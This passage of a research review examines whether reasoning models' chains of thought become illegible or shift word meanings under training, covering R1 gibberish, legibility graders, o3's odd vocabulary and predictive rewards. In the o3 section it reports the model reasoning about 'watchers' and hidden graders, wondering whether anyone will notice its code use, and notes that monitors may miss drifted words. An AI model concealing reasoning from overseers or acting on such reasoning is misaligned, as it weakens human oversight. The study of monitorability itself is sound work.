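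When a model mixes languages, the foreign words look out of place but keep their usual meanings, unlike "punk" in the translation game, which looked normal but had come to mean "child". Language mixing also differs from the clipped shorthand that appeared in DeepSeek's later model V3.2. Counting foreign words therefore reveals little about private codes, and rewarding language consistency does not protect against them.

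Annotators and another model could rewrite R1-Zero's thoughts in plain language, which is some evidence that its words kept their ordinary meanings. But DeepSeek had already discarded the unreadable thoughts. A better test would translate a random sample of mixed thoughts into the question's language and let the model answer from the translations. If accuracy held up, the foreign words were contributing only their ordinary meanings. If it fell, some of them may have come to affect the model's answers in ways those meanings don't explain, although a model that reasons poorly in the question's language might also do worse with a faithful translation. Translating the thoughts into the model's strongest language as well would help distinguish these two explanations.

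A predictive reward on ordinary documents might produce less mixing than these experiments did. A numerical answer is the same in every language, so a model can do all its work in English without losing reward. But the continuation of a Ukrainian web page is in Ukrainian, and some of Quiet-STaR's most useful thoughts were rough drafts of the next words. An English draft would probably help less than a Ukrainian one in predicting the exact words, though calculations might still be more helpful in English. Training one model on Ukrainian text with a predictive reward, and on Ukrainian problems with an outcome reward, would show which effect is stronger.

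## 2025 and 2026: measuring unreadable reasoning and words that change meaning

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose tried to measure more directly whether thoughts make sense, which a count of foreign words can't show. He collected thoughts from a range of reasoning models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade how hard each thought was to read.

In Jose's main run with R1, he removed the answer options from the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond to make them harder, and R1 answered each question three times. Higher grades mean less legible thoughts. R1's thoughts averaged 4.30 and R1-Zero's 4.59, compared with 3.78 for Alibaba's QwQ and about 3.3 for the smaller models distilled from R1. Some of R1's thoughts were gibberish. In one, on a chemistry question, R1 wrote "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" and soon afterwards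 gave the answer as 2.

The two averages for DeepSeek's models are surprisingly close, given the steps DeepSeek took to make R1 readable. A repeat of the experiment suggests a simpler explanation.

### The same model on another server

Jose reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host open models. In his main run, every request went to a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist (2026) reran Jose's code with a different host, Novita.

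| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade (higher is less legible) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Thoughts graded 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With Novita, no thought received a grade above 5, and only three received a 5, mostly for awkward chemical notation and repetition. Both companies served the same trained model, so R1's training alone can't explain the gibberish.

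Jose had earlier suspected that the hosts returning readable thoughts were serving a quantized R1, in which each weight is rounded to fewer bits to save memory. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both used the same 8-bit format. Novita's copy also answered better, which suggests that Targon's was faulty. The 3.9-point gap in correct answers is small for about 300 samples, but the 11.5-point gap in incorrect answers is harder to attribute to chance. On questions where the thoughts from Targon's copy averaged 7 or higher, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

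That 48% is well above Novita's overall error rate of 28.8%, so the questions that produced gibberish on one host were unusually hard even for a copy of the model that stayed readable. A hosting fault could make gibberish increase with difficulty even if the model doesn't need gibberish to solve hard problems. Suppose each token has a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting gibberish that lasts for the rest of the thought. A thought of 1,000 tokens would then turn into gibberish about 5% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 39% of the time. Hard questions tend to need longer thoughts, so they would produce gibberish much more often even if the fault had nothing to do with reasoning.

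Jose found the repeat "pretty convincing". He accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that some of his paper's claims lack good evidence. He said he should have tested how well the model performed on each host instead of relying on the hosts' labels. He thinks his results for Qwen models depend less on the host, but he isn't confident of that. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

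We therefore can't tell from the R1 grades how outcome rewards affect a model's language. DeepSeek's own account of R1-Zero's poor readability does not depend on those grades.

### Does the gibberish do any work?

Jose still thinks models get some use out of illegible reasoning. Readable reasoning might have worked better for R1, but gibberish could still be better than no further reasoning. nostalgebraist agrees that the repeat doesn't test this, because it compares gibberish with readable reasoning. A relevant test would compare gibberish with reasoning that stops where the gibberish begins.

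Researchers can delete the illegible parts and have the model answer from what remains. A drop in accuracy would show that something in the deleted text mattered, but not that it was a hidden calculation. The gibberish about organic products contains the readable words "Answer is" followed by the answer, and deleting them would lower any model's accuracy. Deletion also leaves the model with disjointed text unlike what it normally continues from, and with fewer tokens in which to compute.

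Two controls would help. Deleting the same amount of readable text from similar places would show how much damage any cut does. Replacing the gibberish with random tokens would remove its content but keep the length the same. The first control matters because models can often do without much of their readable reasoning. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports on a study, co-written by Weiyan Shi, in which removing half of the reasoning steps barely lowered a model's performance. If removing gibberish had just as little effect, that would not distinguish it from readable text.

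Jose also tried a method that leaves the thoughts intact. He generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible thoughts led to correct answers more often. Overall, legibility and correctness had very little correlation, though on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with legibility. Some of those links are probably due to chance, since 100 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about five false positives.

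*What counts as illegible reasoning?* inserted complete thoughts into QwQ's context and sampled several answers from each. The less legible thoughts led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length. A long thought can be both more useful and harder to read, so a study that ignores length might wrongly attribute the extra correct answers to the unreadable words.

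### What a grader counts as legible

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got a very different result for R1. They had Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro grade whether a human with the user's language skills could follow each thought, from 0 (total gibberish or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). On hard tests, including GPQA and AIME, R1 received 99.2% of the maximum score. The lowest of the five models, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, received 97.3%.

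No thought scored below 2. The grader took off points mostly for circular or convoluted reasoning, and R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. A separate coverage score measures whether the thought contains every step a user would need to reach the same answer. R1 scored 98.1%.

Emmons and colleagues graded a thought only if the final answer was correct, because a hard problem can confuse a model and make its writing worse. This rule favors readable thoughts. In Jose's data, 42 of the 60 least readable thoughts (those graded 7 or higher) led to wrong answers, so the rule would have excluded most of them. But the rule can't fully explain R1's high readability score, because Novita's run was readable even with the wrong answers included.

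To test the grader, the team damaged good thoughts by encoding the text, changing language every few words, or swapping words for nonsensical ones while keeping the grammar. Legibility scores fell to between 0% and 50%. The grader would therefore probably give a low score to a thought full of swaps such as "eggs" for "Tuesday", but probably not to one that uses a single familiar word with a slightly different meaning, because a human can follow a sentence easily and still misunderstand it.

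Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, replaced the grader with a weaker reader, much as Viteri and colleagues had done with GPT-2.

1. A strong reasoning model solves a problem and writes a thought.
2. A weak model receives the problem and the first few percent of the thought, then tries to finish the solution.
3. The team repeats this with longer and longer portions, up to the whole thought.
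4. The score, which they call transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy across all the portions.

If a(x) is the weak model's accuracy after it has read x percent of the thought, and there are N such percentages, the score is

U = (1/N) · Σ a(x)

A thought that takes the weak model from 30% to 40%, 60% and then 90% scores 55%. One that leaves it at 30% until the last portion, then takes it to 90%, scores only 45%, so the measure favors thoughts that help early. The team also recorded how often additional steps turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

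They collected about 84,000 thoughts from 12 models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. The weak readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but came near the bottom for transfer utility. Emmons and colleagues had given the same model 99.7% for legibility. Its thoughts were concise, repeated little, and probably left out steps that a weaker reader needed. A later version of R1 came third of 12, despite long and repetitive thoughts.

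These results don't establish that better models are harder to follow in general. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.35, which could easily be chance with only 12 models. The team also used only problems that all the large models had solved, so the results provide little evidence about a model's language on problems near the limit of its ability.

Roytburg and colleagues partly address the worry that an outside reader simply copies the answer from the thought. They recorded where the correct answer first appeared and compared this with transfer utility. Transfer utility tended to be lower when the answer appeared later, but the correlations were weak, between −0.12 and −0.27, so copying can explain only a small part of the differences in transfer utility.

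### The odd vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is better evidence of strange language than R1, because OpenAI has examined o3's thoughts at several stages of training. nostalgebraist, who doubted the R1 results, reports that o3's thoughts on GPQA typically begin in odd but legible English and soon decay into phrases such as "vantage parted illusions".

Bronson Schoen and colleagues looked for such words in a 2025 study of deceptive behavior. They compared each word's frequency in o3's thoughts with its frequency in general web text and picked out the extreme outliers. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya give "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" as examples from the model's degenerate reasoning.

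A model can use a word unusually often without changing its meaning. A model working on chemistry, for example, will write "carbonyl" far more often than it appears on the web. Researchers have to read the word in context to tell whether its meaning has changed. In one excerpt, o3 is considering whether anyone will notice that it used code, and writes "They can inspect vantage of conversation". A reader can skip "vantage" and still understand the sentence. Researchers disagree about whether such words serve any function for the model.

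The most extreme passages repeat a few of these words many times, and this repetition seems to have become common later in training than the words themselves. OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning to make it more capable before giving it any safety training. The excerpts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya publish come from late in that first stage. They already contain "vantage", "illusions" and an odd use of "Myself", but no long repetitions. In other transcripts from the same stage, "Myself" and "Redwood" are also common, but strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" are much rarer than in the released model.

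So it's plausible that heavy repetition came with safety training, but not that the odd vocabulary as a whole did. Few transcripts from before safety training are public, and comparing them with later ones can't separate the effect of safety training from other changes OpenAI may have made before release. Still, the timing matters to whether a single reward explains the strange language, because a later stage of training can change how a model thinks even if developers introduced it to improve the model's behavior.

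### Familiar words that come to refer to something else

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found changes in how the model used normal-looking words, which are harder to spot than a phrase like "vantage parted illusions". They studied "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five test scenarios, including one in which the model might falsify a log. For versions of the model from different points in training, they recorded how often each word referred to something outside the scenario, such as a hidden grader or someone monitoring it.

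The four words were rare early in the capabilities training but then became more common, and a growing share of their uses referred to external oversight. The team needed extensive manual review to find these words. Comparing word frequencies had worked better for words like "disclaim", which are strange wherever they appear.

This is the best evidence so far that what ordinary words refer to can change while a large model trains on rewards. It is weaker evidence of a private code, because "watchers" is a reasonable name for people who watch and "scoreboard" is an understandable metaphor for a grading system. The model was also reasoning about oversight more often, so the words may have come to refer to different things because the subject changed.

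Replacing words with synonyms would help show whether the model is using them with a new meaning or only discussing a new subject. If "watchers" is just another term for graders, replacing it with "graders" should barely change the rest of the reasoning or the final action. If the behavior changes more than it does when other words are replaced with synonyms, "watchers" may have acquired a more specific role.

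The word "Redwood" is harder to interpret. METR, which evaluates AI models, noted that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to groups such as Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that "Redwood" can instead stand for nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, the word appeared more often than "OpenAI".

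If they are right, someone could read "Redwood" as the name of an organization and conclude that the model was mistaken, when it was using the name as a loose label for a test. The sentence would still receive a good legibility grade. This misunderstanding could happen without deliberate concealment. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026) reports no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, but a search for hidden messages might not catch a word whose meaning had broadened.

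### Other scripts inside English thoughts

Foreign words have also become more common in at least one later model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) gives figures from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception and sabotage. In GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming, 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the 0.016% in GPT-5. The share was slightly lower in a version of GPT-5.2, at 0.012%, so it did not rise steadily from one model to the next.

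Apollo found that these words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, much like the borrowings in QwQ's Chinese thoughts. The non-Latin words were also more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. The average of one token in 180 may therefore combine many thoughts that have almost no foreign words with a few that have a lot. It would be useful to also report the share of thoughts that contain any.

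The count includes Chinese, Russian and Arabic but misses Spanish and German. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward would hardly discourage language mixing at such a low rate, since a thought with 0.55% of its words in another language would lose only about 0.0055 of reward.

### Thoughts that ignore the problem

The opposite failure is a thought that stays readable but stops responding to the problem. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, an open model that works with images and text, to play a card game called 24 points. The model sees four cards and builds a formula that uses all of them and equals 24. At each step it writes a thought and then adds one number or symbol. It gains 10 points for a correct formula and loses 1 for an incorrect one or an illegal move.

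When the reward depended only on the moves, the thoughts quickly lost their variety. The model wrote that it should append "10" to the formula, whatever cards it saw. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. The thoughts were still ordinary English, but they had become fixed and irrelevant. The same thing happened in a model with 13 billion parameters, and training for twice as long did not help.

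The model may choose "10" because the game counts jacks, queens and kings as 10. About 78% of four-card hands from a standard deck include at least one card worth 10, compared with about 28% for any other given value. For a model that almost never completes a correct formula, "10" is therefore the best single guess at a legal number. Guessing "10" is still a poor strategy, because the number is illegal if it isn't on the cards and useless at most points in the formula.

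To prevent the collapse, the team had GPT-4o check each thought against the cards and correct it where necessary, using a program that finds valid formulas. They trained the model to imitate the corrected thoughts and continued to train its moves with the game's reward.

| Training | Games won |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% |
| Reward for moves only | 2.5% |
| Imitation of corrected thoughts only | 11.0% |
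| Corrected thoughts and reward for moves | 17.5% |

The combination also did better than GPT-4o, which won 13.5% of games with the same program. The corrections had to be good. When GPT-4o rewrote thoughts without the program, the results made little sense and the trained model did not improve. Giving each thought a numerical score, without supplying a better thought, raised the model's points somewhat but not its share of wins.

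Thought collapse was rare in simpler card games. In one of them, rewarding only moves raised success from 59.5% to 90.5%. Leaving thoughts unrewarded is therefore not enough to cause the collapse. Long games and very rare success also seem to matter, because they leave few good thoughts to reinforce. A predictive reward on ordinary text avoids part of this problem, since a thought can receive a small reward for making the next words slightly more likely, even if it doesn't lead to a complete solution.

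The correction also had to continue throughout training. When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced its weight, performance fell short and the fixed thoughts could return. The English of Lu and colleagues' translation agents had similarly deteriorated as soon as the researchers stopped the cycle that preserved it.

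## October 2025 to 2026: predictive rewards on a larger scale, and thoughts that disappear

Wei and colleagues' card-playing model earned points only for its moves, whereas RLP rewards a model only for its thoughts, according to how well they help it predict ordinary text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, use RLP late in pretraining.

1. Pick one token at random in a document.
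2. Show the model the text before that token and sample 16 thoughts, each up to 2,048 tokens long.
3. For each thought, find the log-probability that the model gives the real token with the thought in its context.
4. Subtract the log-probability that a second copy of the model gives the same token without any thought.
5. Compare each result with the average of the 16, and update the model on the thought tokens only.

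After every update, each parameter of the second copy moves 0.1% of the way towards the model's current value, so the copy lags behind the model. The team reasons that a frozen copy would fall too far behind to be a fair comparison, while a copy with no lag would shrink the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. But according to the published algorithm, the copy changes only the size of the reported reward and not what the model learns, because all 16 thoughts share the same second term, which cancels in step 5.

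A run of 200 steps used 512 documents per step, or about 100,000 rewarded positions and 1.6 million thoughts in total. After a longer run on a billion tokens of general text, the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary next-token training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. A 12-billion-parameter model improved from 42.8% to 61.3%. RLP also did better than Reinforcement Pre-Training, an earlier method that rewards a thought only if the model then guesses the next token correctly.

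### Fifty thoughts

The team judged readability by reading 50 randomly chosen thoughts themselves. They describe the thoughts as grammatical, relevant to the context and of consistently high quality, but give no scores and don't compare them with thoughts from before training. Even if 6% of all thoughts were unreadable, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

In the one example given, a news item about a school ornament competition breaks off after "The four winning classes will". The model's thought describes the article as outlining the logistics of a contest and predicts a detail "such as what the winning classes receive". It ends with an instruction to keep the neutral tone of a news report.

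This thought is in clearer English than anything in the Quiet-STaR samples. Much of it probably comes from the prompt, which tells the model to think briefly about what should come next and then continue the text in the same style and tone. The thought follows these instructions almost point by point. It may also contain the next word, since "receive" would fit naturally, but the team doesn't print the actual one.

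Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that RLP should not pull a model away from natural language, because the reward is the likelihood of real text. As evidence, they report that the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell from 5.83 to 4.48. But this argument applies only to the documents the model predicts, since its thoughts could become stranger even as it got better at predicting Wikipedia.

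The printed thought is 44 words long, far below the limit of 2,048 tokens, yet shorter limits lowered the average score. With a limit of 64 tokens, the score was 11.5%, below the 34.0% that the model had scored before training. It was 24.7% with 512 tokens, 38.9% with 1,024, and 42.2% with 2,048 or 4,096. A 44-word thought would roughly fit within 64 tokens, so thoughts about mathematics were probably much longer, or the short limits lowered the score by cutting off the continuation that the prompt also requests.

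### The KL ablation

The same model scored 42.17% on average without a KL penalty, 41.35% with β at 10⁻⁴, and 41.44% with β at 10⁻³. The penalty also used more memory and slowed each step, so the team dropped it.

A difference of 0.7 to 0.8 points may well be chance. The stronger penalty did slightly better than the weaker one, which is odd if the penalty itself does the harm, and the results on individual tests went in both directions. In another ablation, the team varied how quickly the second copy follows the model, and the average score ranged from 38.82% to 39.54%. This setting should have made no difference, because the copy cancels out of the update. Unless the team's code departs from the published algorithm, that spread of 0.72 points is chance variation between runs.

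The team compared only accuracy, so we don't know whether the penalty made the thoughts more readable. The penalty may have had little effect at these strengths. In the example of Anna, a β of 10⁻³ was far too weak to keep the readable thought ahead of the fragment at the optimum.

### Short answers

RLP scores one token at a time. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, at Meta and two universities, instead scored whole reference answers and compared short ones with long ones. They started from two 3-billion-parameter models that already followed instructions, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

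Two of their datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short answers that a program can check. The team compared exact-match, probability and log-probability rewards on both. They also used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to answer without writing a thought first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model always picks its most likely next token.

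| Model and data | Before | Exact match | Probability | Log-probability | Fine-tuned, no thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 18.3 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 9.9 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 | 11.5 |

Here thoughts raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the three rewards did about equally well. But on MATH, Llama's perplexity on the reference answers was 2.2 after training on log-probability, 7.1 after training on probability and 13.9 after training on exact matches. Because the logarithm magnifies changes in small probabilities, only the log-probability reward strongly discourages confident errors. The models trained on it also spread probability over more answers, so they did worse when answers were sampled at random from those probabilities.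 Llama then got 34.7% of the MATH problems right, compared with 41.4% after training on exact matches.

Under the log-probability reward, thoughts shortened at first but then grew again. Llama's thoughts on MATH began at 327 tokens and ended at 299. In the other three combinations of model and dataset, thoughts ended longer than they began, and Qwen's on DeepScaleR grew from 218 tokens to 533.

### Long answers

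The other two datasets have about 50,000 training examples each. NuminaProof contains theorems with written proofs, and Alpaca contains everyday instructions with mostly long replies. No program can check these answers, but a model can compute their probability. The thoughts did not recover in the runs on these two datasets.

| Model and data | Thought length before | After log-probability reward | After probability reward |
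|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474.0 | 9.1 | 469.6 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 225.6 | 5.3 | 225.2 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134.2 | 14.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 83.7 | 16.7 | 16.6 |

These counts include the five formatting tokens that a model uses even when it writes no thought. Qwen's 5.3 tokens on proofs therefore contain almost no thought, and Llama's 9.1 contain about four tokens of content.

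The models had in effect turned into ordinary fine-tuned models. Llama's perplexity on proofs fell from 3.62 to 3.04 with the log-probability reward, and fine-tuning without thoughts also gave 3.04. For Qwen, both methods gave 2.77. Averaging Llama's predictions over 32 sampled thoughts gave the same score on proofs, to four decimal places, as using a single thought, so its remaining thoughts must have been nearly identical or their differences must have had no effect.

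Thoughts on proofs stayed at full length with the probability reward, but only because this reward provided almost no training signal on answers this long. At Llama's initial average log-probability per token, a 300-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸. Alpaca was a partial exception, since thoughts there shrank with this reward too.

### Why shorter thoughts scored better

To find out what pushed the thoughts to shrink, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took Llama before any training and sampled 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 problems. On both MATH and NuminaProof, longer thoughts for a given problem tended to be followed by a lower log-probability for the correct answer.

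Pooling the thoughts from all the proof problems hid the effect and made the correlation slightly positive. But the learning rule compares thoughts about the same problem, so only the correlation within each problem can affect training. With plain probability on MATH, the within-problem correlation was slightly positive, which fits the fact that those runs had no early dip.

The logarithm may explain the difference. Suppose that without a thought, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40. With a thought, it gives the right answer 0.95 half the time, but the other half the thought leads to a wrong answer and the right one gets only 0.05. Thinking raises the average probability from 0.40 to 0.50, so the probability reward favors it. But the logarithm penalizes low probabilities heavily, so thinking lowers the average log-probability from −0.92 to −1.52, and the log-probability reward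 favors answering without a thought.

Training can later reverse this. If nine in ten thoughts succeed and the rest leave the right answer with a probability of 0.20, the average log-probability with a thought is −0.21, which is again higher than without one. That would produce the dip and recovery on short answers.

Another of the team's rewards partly tests whether the heavy penalty for bad thoughts caused the collapse. This reward, from a method called JEPO, averages the probabilities from four thoughts before taking the logarithm, so a single bad thought lowers the reward much less. With it, Llama's thoughts on proofs ended at 34.1 tokens instead of 9.1, and Qwen's at 14.1 instead of 5.3. On Alpaca it made almost no difference. The heavy penalty may therefore explain some of the collapse, but clearly not all of it.

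Kwiatkowski and colleagues considered several other explanations and say that they have no complete one.

The simplest explanation is that the models were not used to predicting a reference answer after a thought. At the start, they predicted it better directly after the question. To remove this handicap, the team had a model write thoughts and fine-tuned it to predict the reference answers that followed, without training the thoughts themselves. When training started from this fine-tuned model, thoughts on proofs still shrank, but most settled at 100 to 200 tokens. The predictions were only as good as those from ordinary fine-tuning, so the thoughts brought no visible benefit.

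Long thoughts may also take longer to train, since it is harder to tell which of several hundred tokens contributed to the reward. If so, more training should help. The team points out that Tang and colleagues, who introduced JEPO in 2025, trained about ten times longer with larger batches and eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers. This result is the best reason to doubt that the collapse is inevitable.

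Another possibility is that a long answer leaves room for silent reasoning. The network computes at every token of a proof and can use some of that computation to prepare for later tokens, while an answer such as "42" has almost no tokens in which to do this. The team suggests testing this with answers of intermediate length.

Proofs pose a further problem because a theorem can often be proved in several ways. A thought that contains a sound proof other than the reference makes the reference less likely. The reader also sees the earlier steps of the reference proof as it predicts the later ones, and those steps soon guide it better than any plan made in advance.

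### Paying for longer thoughts

Kwiatkowski and colleagues then tried to keep the thoughts from shrinking. One measure was a KL penalty, at increasing strengths. The other was a charge for short thoughts:

r · min(|T| − L, 0)

Here |T| is the length of the thought, L is a threshold between 100 and 500 tokens, and r is the penalty for each token by which the thought falls short of L. They set r from the first 40 steps of the original runs, dividing the gain in reward by the number of tokens lost. For instance, if the thoughts had shrunk by 400 tokens while the reward rose by 40, r would be 0.1, and shortening a thought below the threshold would no longer raise the net reward on average.

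Both measures kept the thoughts long but made the predictions worse. With a stronger KL penalty or a higher threshold, the thoughts were longer and the log-probability of the reference answer was lower.

The penalties lowered accuracy because they made the models keep thoughts that were getting in the way, not because they made them write in plain English. The length penalty doesn't even favor readable thoughts, since 300 tokens of filler satisfy it as well as 300 tokens of argument. The KL penalty does favor ordinary text, but the writer and reader share their weights, so a penalty that limits how much the writer changes may also keep the reader from learning how reference proofs look. This could explain some of the lost accuracy, and testing a penalty that doesn't restrict the reader would help show how much.

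### Plans for the next chapter of a novel

Thoughts do not always disappear when the text to be predicted is long. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained models to plan chapters of novels. The chapters average about 2,500 tokens. They bought 30 recent books and trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 of them. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, receives the previous chapter, notes on the plot and characters, and a short synopsis of what comes next. It reasons about this material and ends with a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the real chapter from the same material and the plan.

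Their measure is the percentage by which the plan lowers perplexity:

I = 100 · (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

The reward is 0 if I is below 0.05, 0.5 if it is below 1, 0.9 if it is below 2, and 1 if it is 2 or more. The percentages look small because perplexity is an average per token. Over a chapter of 2,450 tokens, a 2% improvement makes the whole text about 10²¹ times more probable.

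Before training, the average plan made predictions 0.06% worse. Under a plain log-probability reward, an empty plan would have scored higher than the average one, as on the proofs. The thresholds remove that advantage, since empty and harmful plans both get a reward of 0 and only a helpful plan gets more. The reader is also frozen, so unlike Kwiatkowski and colleagues' models, it can't increase the reward by learning the style of the text. The reward can increase only if the plans get better.

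The thoughts stayed about the same length, averaging 777 words before training and 796 after. People who work in creative writing preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans to those based on the untrained model's plans with an estimated probability of 65%, though this estimate comes from only 20 comparisons.

After training, more of the wording in the thoughts was copied from the material that the model had received. The share of three-word sequences that appeared word for word in that material rose from 39% to 70%. In a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, it rose from 38% to 51%. A legibility grader would miss this drift because copied sentences are readable. It is unclear why copying increased, since the reader already has the material. Repeating the relevant parts just before the chapter may draw attention to them, or copying may be safer than inventing.

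Gurung and Lapata print thoughts from before and after training, about a novel in which girls in a home for unwed mothers try witchcraft. The 7-billion-parameter model's early thought is full of the placeholder "source A says X", apparently copied from its instructions, but a readable plan follows. The thought from after training still contains the placeholder, followed by real sentences about the story. It then moves from the next chapter to the end of the book and closes with a string of near-identical sentences about closure and satisfaction. This later thought improved the prediction by 2.58%, compared with 1.50% for the early one.

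"Source A says X" means nothing to a human or machine reading this thought. It probably survived because it did no harm, or because it came before the plan and the frozen reader never saw it. Either could have happened without the model developing a private code.

Gurung and Lapata used almost no KL penalty, setting β to 10⁻⁶. They found that a low value improved performance, and thought the reward was robust enough to need only a weak penalty. They also acknowledged significant repetition in some thoughts and suggested that a stronger penalty or more data might reduce it.

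### Crediting individual tokens

All these methods give every token in a thought the same credit, which is how placeholders and stray words can survive. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, combined a log-probability reward with a separate signal for each token. It compares how likely the current model finds the token when it has been told the answer with how likely the reference model finds it without the answer:

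s = log π(token | question, answer) − log π_ref(token | question)

Both terms also depend on the earlier tokens of the thought. In principle, this gives more credit to words that point towards the answer than to words that are merely present. But we can add and subtract log π(token | question) to split the signal into two parts:

s = [log π(token | question, answer) − log π(token | question)] + [log π(token | question) − log π_ref(token | question)]

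The first bracket measures what knowing the answer adds. The second is the quantity that a KL penalty penalizes, but here it increases the token's credit. If the model has developed an odd habit of overusing a word, that word gets extra credit just because it is more common than it used to be.

This may partly explain why the unrestricted version was unstable. Its KL divergence from the reference model swung widely during training. Piao and Park stabilized it by clipping extreme values and preventing the signal from reversing the overall assessment of a thought. Fewer than 5% of tokens needed clipping. With these limits, average accuracy rose from 31.5% to 34.0% in mathematics and science, and from 36.4% to 37.0% on general tests. They warn that the signal may still pick up "spurious lexical, formatting, or answer-revealing cues".

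### What keeps thoughts alive

| Study | Text to predict | Longest thought allowed | Reader | β | Thoughts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | one token | 2,048 tokens | shares the writer's weights | 0 | grammatical in a sample of 50 |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues, short answers | a mathematical result | 1,024 tokens | shares weights and learns the answers | 0.001 | 299 to 533 tokens |
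| Kwiatkowski and colleagues, long answers | a proof or reply | 1,024 tokens | shares weights and learns the answers | 0 | 5 to 17 tokens |
| Gurung and Lapata | a chapter | 2,048 tokens | frozen | 0.000001 | about 800 words, much of it copied |

The length of the answer can't be the whole explanation, because thoughts persisted for the longest texts in the table and can also disappear when answers are very short. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes training with an outcome reward on matters of judgment, where the answer is a single label. A model that guessed the label outright improved faster than one that reasoned first, and after about 70 steps the thoughts shrank to almost nothing. In these cases, as with the proofs, the model could get as much reward or more without thinking early in training.

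A prompt is not enough to prevent this. Kwiatkowski and colleagues told their models to reason before answering and wrote the marker that opens the thought, but the models closed the thought almost immediately. Prompts seem to have more influence on what the remaining thoughts look like, as with RLP's note about the news report's tone and the placeholder in the story plans.

The starting model also matters. In the experiments on subjective tasks, a Qwen model's reasoning collapsed, while a Mistral model continued to benefit from its reasoning. Developers can also prepare a model before reinforcement learning, as in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), where the model first learns to imitate a teacher's thoughts on pretraining text. But such preparation has limits, since the warm start on proofs preserved some of the thoughts without making them useful.

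The two studies of long texts differ in their readers, rewards, models and subject matter, so we can't yet tell which difference kept the story plans from disappearing. Training on NuminaProof with a frozen reader, and separately with a reward that never falls below zero, would distinguish the two most likely causes. It would also produce a set of long thoughts that persisted because they improved prediction, which the proof experiments lacked, and someone could then grade the language of those thoughts.

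## 2026: new language, human shorthand or useless residue

Researchers looking at the same strange thoughts still disagree about what produced them. In online discussions in 2026, they proposed four main explanations, some of which are compatible.

- **Default drift.** The reward doesn't hold word meanings in place, so they change during training unless developers intervene. Bronson Schoen, who documented changing word meanings in the study published by OpenAI, is the main defender of this view. He doesn't think models invent a language from nothing. He compares o3's thoughts before safety training to his own notes on a phone, a shorthand that evolved over time and that other people probably couldn't read.
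- **Inherited style.** Odd thoughts imitate text the model has already learned from, such as people's hurried notes. A writer known as 1a3orn makes this case, and nostalgebraist also thinks that much depends on the starting model. If they are right, researchers should be able to trace odd wording to earlier data, and a model that starts with readable thoughts may well keep them.
- **Residue.** Strange tokens do no work, and training reinforces them only because they accompanied success. Removing them should then do little harm. Schoen, 1a3orn and nostalgebraist all think o3's long repetitions are probably useless, but Schoen rejects the idea that every use of its odd words is.
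- **Compression.** Many developers charge models for long thoughts, and the models respond by fitting more into fewer tokens. Schoen expects this to happen alongside drift. Odd forms should then be shorter than the plain English they replace.

### Abbreviations that save no tokens

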